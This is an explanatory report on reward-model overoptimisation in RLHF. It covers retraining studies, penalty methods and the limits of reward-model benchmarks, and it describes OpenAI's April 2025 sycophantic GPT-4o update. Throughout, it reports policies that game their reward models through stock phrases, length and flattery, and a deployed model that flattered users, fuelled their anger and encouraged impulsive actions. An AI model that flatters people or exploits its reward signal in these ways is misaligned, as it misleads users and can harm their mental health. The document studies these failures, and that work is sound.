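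All these labels were on the original policy's outputs. Retraining adds labels on the outputs that the policy has moved on to, and Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much that should help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly retrained judge at the start of each, and every stage follows the same curve from its own starting point. Each stage then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

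R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of retraining is the last term, βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and d = 10, one stage reaches 7.7 points, four reach 9.1 and eight reach 9.8, so each doubling of the number of stages adds 0.7 points. Retraining does not change the α term, which includes the progress lost to random error.

Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It holds only if every retrained judge is as good on the new outputs as the first judge was on the original ones. That is doubtful, because Anthropic and Meta both found that pairs of outputs become harder to judge as policies improve.

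### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining. They used small models: a policy with 410 million parameters, judges with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of chatbot requests, and the gold model labelled pairs of the policy's answers. The researchers trained a new judge on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

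Anyone who retrains a judge has to decide what to do with the old labels, the old judges and the old policy. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each.

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the new judge | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels | All labels worked best |
| Which score the policy is trained on | Newest judge; average or minimum of all judges' scores; one judge with averaged weights | Little difference with small judges |
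| Where the policy restarts | Last round's policy; a blend of earlier policies; the original policy | The original policy was safest |

After one round, gold scores collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, they stayed above zero at the same divergence, whichever labels the judge had trained on, as long as the policy restarted from the original policy.

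The version that used only the newest labels is good evidence that freshness matters. Its first and fourth judges each trained on answers to 1,000 instructions, but the fourth held up far better. The difference was that the answers it trained on came from a policy that had already been through training. Using all the labels worked better still, but by the fourth round that judge had four times as many. A sample from all four rounds, limited to the size of a single round, was only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so the extra benefit probably came more from the number of labels than from the variety of older outputs. Meta's practice of keeping every old batch for its chat characters fits this result.

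The policy's starting point also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, partly because prolonged training had made its outputs less varied. With labels combined in the same way, policies that restarted from the original improved in every round. Blending the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. A company that retrains its judge after a failure like V12 may therefore gain little if it keeps training the damaged policy. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic restarted from the original policy each time, although this discards whatever the policy learned in the previous round.

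Combining old judges seemed to have no benefit with the 70-million-parameter models. With larger models, taking the average or minimum of the old judges' scores worked almost as well as training one judge on all the labels. The best method may depend on model size, and commercial judges are hundreds of times larger than any that Wolf and colleagues tested.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds of retraining, whichever method the researchers used, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three. The researchers also compared the full distribution of the judge's scores with that of the gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the top-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

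Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the retraining cycle would ever settle. It would if it reached a stable judge, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of a policy trained against it. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in rewards can lead to a very different policy. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a developer can eventually stop retraining.

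### Reweighting the old labels

Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes retraining the judge on the old ones, with more weight on the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π(A) is the probability that a policy writes answer A, the weight for a pair of answers A and B is

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

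If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write A, and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times as much.

The weighted loss, averaged over the old policy's outputs, equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's outputs. With enough labels, the reweighted judge therefore approaches the best judge available for the current policy, a property statisticians call consistency. This guarantee applies only to the judge, not to the policy trained against it. It also requires a great many labels when some weights are large, because a few pairs then dominate the training.

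The method worked as intended on a toy problem in which the policy chose points on a plane instead of writing text. Ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it. Reweighting after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum by the third stage.

With text, the weights vary so much that the researchers flattened them by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely under the current policy then counts only 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed, so almost nothing is left of the correction that the theory describes.

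When a small model summarised Reddit posts, the gold model rated its summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time after three stages with reweighting, averaged over three runs. The gain was similar when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model. On chatbot requests, the gain was only about 3 points.

A second change explains much of this. Training normally penalises the policy for moving away from the original policy. At each new stage, the researchers reset that reference point to the latest policy, so it could move further. They tested the changes separately, in single runs on summaries.

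| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Distance measured from the latest policy, original judge | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point, without retraining the judge, produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The other 4.2 could easily be due to chance, because the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no consistent trend, when the researchers varied the flattening power between 0.001 and 0.03. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that old labels can replace new ones.

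The same paper tested a rival method that collects outputs from the current policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the judge on them. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons, including summaries, where its win rate was 57.1%. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to write their own version of the method and its results varied widely between runs. Still, showing a judge new outputs probably helps little unless the labels contain new information about which outputs are better.

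### Correcting known faults

Developers can train for much longer on mathematics and code than on open-ended tasks, because a program can check the answer against a key or run the code through tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied two tasks with no such check, counselling and creative writing. Most of the team works at Sword Health, a health-care company, and their experiments are much closer to commercial practice than the earlier ones. The policy had 35 billion parameters, and the counselling judge was trained on about 30,000 preference pairs based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

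The researchers estimated true quality with an outside benchmark instead of a gold model. For counselling, they used MindEval, a set of mental-health support conversations that a language model grades. When they trained the policy on the reward model alone, the policy's MindEval score reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising.

The policy had developed habits that it repeated across replies. About 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and many ended by offering the patient two options to choose from. On the writing task, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. None of these habits would look like an error in a single reply, which may be why a judge that scores one reply at a time rewarded them. Showing the judge up to four of the policy's own replies in a conversation did not help,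 and MindEval scores again rose and then fell.

The researchers then tried to repair the judge. They had a list of the bad habits, compiled during another training run, and many replies that showed them. They paired replies that showed at least one habit with better replies to the same prompts. The better replies showed none of the habits, and the original judge had scored them in the top quarter. This gave the researchers about 15,000 pairs to add to the original 30,000.

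The old judge was 78.48% accurate on the reward model's test set, and the new one was 78.61% accurate. A policy trained against the new judge exploited it too, mostly through different behaviors, and MindEval scores rose and fell as before. Accuracy on a fixed test had not revealed either judge's weaknesses, and the public benchmarks developers use to compare judges have the same problem.

Baldo and colleagues' result shows that removing the faults on a list leaves a judge open to exploitation through others, but it does not show that retraining fails. They made a single repair, and no psychologist or other person labelled the new pairs. A language model decided which replies showed a listed bad habit, and the original judge decided which of the rest were good. Any habit that the judge overrated and the list omitted could have passed into the "better" replies. Wolf and colleagues got their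 improvement from fresh gold verdicts on the policy's latest outputs, over several rounds, and Ziegler and colleagues got theirs on summaries from fresh human labels.

### Penalties written during training

The list of habits came from the method that Baldo and colleagues recommend instead, which they call Dynalize. It leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

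Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies and their scores to look for undesirable habits that the reward model appears to score highly. It can then add one penalty to a list. A smaller language model checks every reply in training against the whole list. A penalty is removed when the sampled replies no longer trigger it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties for faults ranging from stock phrases to poor content. In effect, the method adds an LLM judge to the reward model and keeps revising the judge's rubric while the policy trains.

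GLM 5.2 also graded the MindEval conversations, so it could have given the policy higher scores for avoiding the behaviors it penalized. The researchers had other models, including Kimi K3, grade the same policies, and the policy's advantage remained.

| Counselling policy | Peak, graded by GLM 5.2 | Final, graded by GLM 5.2 | Peak, graded by Kimi K3 | Final, graded by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
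| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

The penalties reduced reward only slightly. Late in training, the average reward model score was 0.92 with them and 1.00 without. On the writing task, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. They also helped when the researchers used them with the repaired judge.

The score still fell from 3.92 to 3.80 under Baldo and colleagues' method, which they say stops the decline. It may be fairer to compare the method with stopping ordinary training at its best point, where the policy scored 3.69. Training with the penalties beat that score by 0.11 at the end and by 0.23 at its peak. These gains are real but modest, and the method requires a second model to process every reply.

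Scores improved by far the most on the part of MindEval that grades whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Many of the penalties target similar faults. Scores on the other four parts, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, also rose, by between 0.19 and 0.35 points compared with the end of ordinary training.

The method can only penalise a habit after it has appeared in several of the sampled replies, and only if a language model identifies it as a fault. It could therefore miss rare mistakes, as well as common ones that language models tend to rate favourably. MindEval shares the second weakness because its grades come from language models, not patients or psychologists. Human grading would not easily settle the matter, since Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about AI responses even when they shared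 a calibrated rubric.

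## Benchmark scores as a pass mark for judges

Baldo and colleagues' repaired judge scored almost the same as the old one on a fixed test, and policies learned to exploit both. Developers still use fixed tests to choose a judge or to decide whether to replace one with a retrained version. The alternative is to train a policy against each judge and have people rate the results, which is slow and expensive. A benchmark is a public test that anyone can run, often in minutes. A pass mark on a benchmark makes sense only if training against judges above it generally produces better policies than training against judges below it.

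### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. The best judges soon scored about 95%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people typed into a chatbot and that no earlier test had used. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the judge has to score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The final score is the average over six domains: factuality, maths, safety, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter u), focus (whether the answer addresses the question) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good judge scores every right answer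 above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

Few of these verdicts are human preferences. Programs checked the precise instructions, two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, and the researchers verified the maths and safety items by hand. The benchmark therefore measures whether a judge recognises correct answers, which is not quite the same as predicting people's ratings.

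Leading judges scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format. If its errors are independent, a judge that wins 90% of two-way comparisons beats all three wrong answers only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The table applies this calculation to scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Judge | RewardBench | Expected with three wrong answers | RewardBench 2 |
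|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |

All eight earlier open reward models in that comparison scored 6 to 17 points below the expected figure. Of the two general language models, GPT-4o almost matched it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it by 5 points. The calculation is rough, because errors on a hard prompt tend to occur together and the two benchmarks cover different subjects. But the pattern is what one would expect if developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspected this too, because scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' judges than for their own.

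Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best score in their results, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions. In June 2026, it still led the earlier judges listed in *Skill-RM* (2026).

JudgeBench is a narrower test. *FastGuide* (2026) describes each item as a pair of answers from the same model, one correct and one with a subtle error, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding. The leading Skywork judge scored 80.0 and GPT-4o 59.8. But scores from different papers are not always comparable. ArmoRM, an older reward model, scored 59.7 in *Skywork-Reward-V2* but 53.2 in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), so whether it met a pass mark of 55 would depend on which paper's score was used. A reward model with fixed weights should give the same scores to the same answers, so the difference presumably comes from how the two teams ran the test.

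### High scores and weak policies

Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted how useful a judge was for best-of-n selection. They had 113 judges choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to tasks that included maths, coding and factual questions. A judge's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices. They had also tried stronger models, but too many of those models' answers were correct for the choice of judge to matter much, so the 0.87 is evidence about selecting from a fairly weak model's answers.

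The result was very different when the researchers trained the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning against 17 judges. They averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before training.

| Judges | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
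| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Only two judges would have met a pass mark of 70, and their policies improved by 0.4 and 1.7 points. The judge that scored 49.8 would have failed, although its policy improved by 6.1 points. Among the 14 judges that scored above 45, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's result is −0.72. That figure depends on which judges the researchers chose to test, so it does not mean that better scores generally produce worse policies. A pass mark of 45 would have been useful because it would have rejected all three spoiled judges and none of the others.

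The researchers' explanation is that a judge works best when it comes from the same line of models as the policy and has trained on similar prompts. In the cleanest comparison, which held the preference data and training settings fixed, policies trained with two Tulu-based judges scored 59.5 and 60.3, while one trained with a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 56.4. Llama Instruct and Tulu descend from the same Meta model, so even a fairly close relative was a poor match. But the experiment tested only this mismatch, and other model families might behave differently. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training method to their own model instead of using the judge itself. The policy and reward models for Meta's chat characters already shared a base model.

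### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used human votes to measure the trained policies. It introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first is a set of 16,038 human comparisons between answers from 20 models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. The second is a set of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

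To find out which measurements were useful, the researchers ran nine training runs that differed only in the judge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each judge scored the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of such pairs, to make the highest-scoring answers more likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies blind and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

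The researchers had picked judges that did well on RewardBench, but only four of the nine policies clearly beat the original model. Another was slightly ahead and four were slightly behind, but these five differences were within the margin of error. The best policy would win about 55% of votes against the original.

Accuracy on individual human comparisons predicted the votes best, and the benchmark's overall correlation with them was 0.77. A judge's ability to reproduce people's ranking of the 20 chatbots barely predicted the votes. A judge can rank chatbots correctly because its errors average out over thousands of answers, but training uses the individual verdicts, including the wrong ones. Accuracy predicted the votes slightly better, with a correlation of 0.80, when the researchers gave most weight to each judge's weakest categories. They think this is because a policy can exploit a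 weakness in any one category. Among these judges, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the votes.

Nine judges are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many metrics before settling on the best. The votes also came from the same website as the test data, which probably favoured their benchmark over RewardBench. Four of the researchers had worked on Athene, the model family behind the two most successful judges, although the blind voting limits that concern.

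Malik and colleagues later ran PPE on their own 17 judges. Like RewardBench 2, it gave high scores to some judges that did little to improve the policies trained with them. The three judges built on Llama Instruct scored between 63.2% and 63.5% on the human comparisons, among the highest of the group, but the policies trained with them improved by no more than 2.3 points.

### Tests closer to the job

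A benchmark may predict results better when it resembles the judge's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training runs with 17 judges. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. For language models that call software tools, *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between scores on a specialised test and best-of-32 results.

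Each of these papers introduces the benchmark that does better in its own comparison, sometimes by a very small margin. *PRMB* (2026) presents its counselling benchmark as a better guide than RewardBench 2 because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine judges were tested, far too few to show a real difference between those correlations. The best-of-n results also measured how closely the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's reference reply, not whether they helped anyone.

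For judges that explain their verdicts, checking the explanations may help more than changing the prompts. In *R-Align* (2026), ordinary accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, partly because all the judges scored between 73% and 76%. A stricter score that also considered whether the judge's reasons were sound correlated at 0.95. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may pick the wrong one when the policy's outputs change.

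### Biases that an average can hide

Position bias affects judges that read two answers together. In Norman and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off an even split. The usual correction, used in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels the advantage of either position but doesn't make the judge better at telling which answer is better. A judge that always picks the first answer will be right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. It's therefore useful to report how often the verdict changes with the order. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no position bias.

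Length bias can increase during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes under the same training recipe. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, lengths stayed much more stable. Longer answers are not reliably better. In Frick and colleagues' tests, a dummy judge based only on length picked the correct answer 46% of the time, and 31% on code.

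One way to correct for length is to balance it in the training pairs, as Meta did. Another is to adjust the results statistically, as *Nemotron-Cascade* did when comparing policies. Oprea and Bâra instead give length to the reward model as a separate input, along with toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt. This makes the influence of length easier to inspect, but the model can still learn to reward length, so someone has to remove or limit that part of the score.

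Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family. Malik and colleagues measured it by having judges with different base models rank the same answers to 977 prompts. Judges from each family ranked that family's answers higher than the other judges did, and differences in quality could not explain this because every judge saw the same answers. The effect was statistically significant but slight. Benchmark designers usually correct for it by including answers from many models, and developers can choose a judge from another family. In the same study, however, judges from the policy's own family worked best for training, so choosing one from another family makes more sense when the purpose is to compare products from different companies.

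Biases can also cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour them about gender and professions, so their overall bias could be close to zero. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to show less racial and religious stereotyping. For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The wording of the prompt made a larger difference. INF-ORM, which tops the RewardBench table above, scored 39% on one set of moral questions with the original prompt and 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction.

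### From a pass to safe use

A judge that passes has shown it can assess the benchmark's answers, but the answers it will judge in use may not resemble them. The answers in RewardBench 2 came mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and a newer model's mistakes are likely to be different and harder to spot.

Leaked test items can also inflate a score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez say the developers of one Skywork judge removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Leaks can spread from one judge to another, since 16 of the top 20 judges on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Frick and colleagues suggest periodically replacing PPE's human comparisons with new votes, which would deal with most leaks and bring in newer models.

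Neither measure accounts for errors that are rare in the test but common after optimisation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that makes the judge give it the top score, however bad it is. The quirk would affect at most 0.4% of test items with four answers each, too few to notice, but 1.6% of choices in best-of-16 and 63% in best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to include it in every reply. Something like this already happens on a small scale. Frick and colleagues found that many judges chose worse code as the number of candidates grew towards 32, and Wang and colleagues saw some judges' performance level off or decline in a similar test.

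Fresh human labels on the system's own outputs can fix some of the problems with benchmark scores. They let developers test the judge on the kind of outputs it will have to score, and nobody can have trained a judge on them beforehand. The sample should include the answers the judge scores highest, because optimisation favours those answers and a random sample will contain few of them.

To decide whether a new judge should replace an old one, people only need to label the pairs on which the two disagree. Suppose the judges disagree on 60 of 300 pairs. On the other 240, both are right or both are wrong, so those pairs don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If people side with the new judge on 40 of the 60 and the old one on 20, the new judge is about 7 percentage points more accurate on the full set. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of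 the time.

Even this result applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. Once training against the new judge begins, the policy may learn to exploit judge errors that did not appear in the 300 pairs. To find those errors before adopting the judge, a developer has to train a trial policy against it and have people label that policy's outputs.

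## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

User testing before release doesn't always reveal a model's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it. Within days of the full release, the company withdrew the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI attributed this to changes in the mixture of rewards used in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

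### Five days in April

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. The company did not announce it because it expected the change to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

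On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided on Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for about five days.

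### Several rewards added together

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and training makes answers with a higher weighted total more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and how recent its data was.

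OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that signal measured.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job to sell candles. A candid answer asks about savings and customers, while a flattering one praises the user's courage. The primary signal slightly prefers the candid answer, and the thumbs signal prefers the flattering one. (All the numbers are invented.)

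| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Thumbs signal | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Total with 90% primary, 10% thumbs | 6.90 | 6.82 |
| Total with 75% primary, 25% thumbs | 6.75 | 6.85 |

Once the thumbs signal has more than a sixth of the weight, flattering answers rank above candid ones. Training then pushes the policy towards flattery, even though the primary signal still scores candid answers higher by the same margin as before.

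The same arithmetic shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. If a second new signal scores the answers the same way as the thumbs signal, and each gets 10% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 6.84 and the candid one 6.80. With only one of the signals, at 10%, the candid answer still scores higher. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have missed an effect like this until it evaluated the finished model.

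A judge that predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings perfectly would still reward flattery if users rated flattering answers more highly. Checking the judge against new ratings would not reveal a fault, and retraining it would not help, as with Meta's engagement ratings. In ordinary overoptimisation the policy exploits the judge's mistakes, but here the judge has made none. Meta decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward for its chat characters.

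### What the checks reported

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Staff who talked to the model at length and judged how it felt | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
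| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None in the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users who wanted help doing harm. A model that agrees too readily with ordinary users would probably pass them.

OpenAI overruled its testers and released the update because of the A/B test results, and it later called that decision wrong. But the testers had not made a clear case against the update. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If a company withheld every update that someone found slightly off, it might never release one.

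OpenAI should have trusted the A/B test less, because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting better ones. A good result on that measure showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the answers were better. The A/B test that revealed the problem with Meta's V12 had measured something other than the ratings used in training.

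A sycophancy test would have given OpenAI firmer evidence than the testers' unease. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published one 18 months earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked assistants for feedback on the same poem, argument or maths solution with and without a user comment, such as one saying they really liked it. The five assistants they examined, including OpenAI's GPT-4, gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text. In another test, they told the assistant that its correct answer was wrong and recorded how often it backed down. OpenAI had its own research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the release process.

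### What would now stop a launch

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to that process. It also said that it would treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could now be enough to block one, even when an A/B test looked good. Other changes included better offline and A/B tests, a list of known limitations with each update, and a trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback.

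These commitments give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI didn't say how sycophantic a model would have to be to fail, or how many testers would have to object. Someone still has to decide whether testers' sense that a model is "slightly off" outweighs A/B tests showing that users like it, and OpenAI got that decision wrong in April.

In its first post, OpenAI had also said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when people come to regret advice that pleased them at the time, but not when they remain grateful for bad advice.

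### Why ratings favour agreement

OpenAI's explanation depends on users' ratings favouring agreeable answers, although the company wrote only that they sometimes can. Research by others supports this, but the preference is often small.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people prefer sycophantic answers in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer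 more likely to be chosen.

In the same paper, when users stated a common misconception, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with them above a plain correction 95% of the time. But the agreeing answer was the one that another reward model had rated highest out of 4,096 attempts, and the correction came without an explanation. When the correction did explain the error, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood could fool these raters, rather than whether they liked hearing that they were right, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

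Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Across the three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who talked with the endorsing assistant were also about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward based on participants' ratings would have been higher for the replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

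These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant, so they cannot show whether people prefer extra flattery to ordinary politeness. Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of them, while another 198 used one for feedback on emails. The "objective" persona, which was told to put accuracy before agreement, was accurate 81.9% of the time when users pressed it to change its answers, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

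People did not rate the two sycophantic personas significantly higher than the ordinary model. This could mean that people penalise an assistant for agreeing less than usual but don't reward it for agreeing more. But the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, and each study had about 50 people per persona, so the studies could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

Given a choice of assistants, people also lean towards the agreeable one. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user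 liked an answer because they felt understood or because the advice was useful.

The evidence closest to OpenAI's new signal comes from thumbs ratings on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's theory of persecution or script every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The data cover only users who chose to leave a rating and don't show how they would have rated a more challenging reply.

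In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. They used an LLM judge to rate how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, people picked the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% for Chatbot Arena, but only 52% for Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right.

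The sets differed most when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The margin was 3.4 points for Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 for Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would make the Arena margin uncertain by about 13 points either way. Still, Arena visitors are real users rating replies to their own messages, like people who click thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. Crowdworkers' ratings may not have the same bias, so adding users' ratings could increase the reward for flattery even if the existing human labels were fairly sound.

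Using an LLM judge instead of people does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when it was trained against rubrics that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

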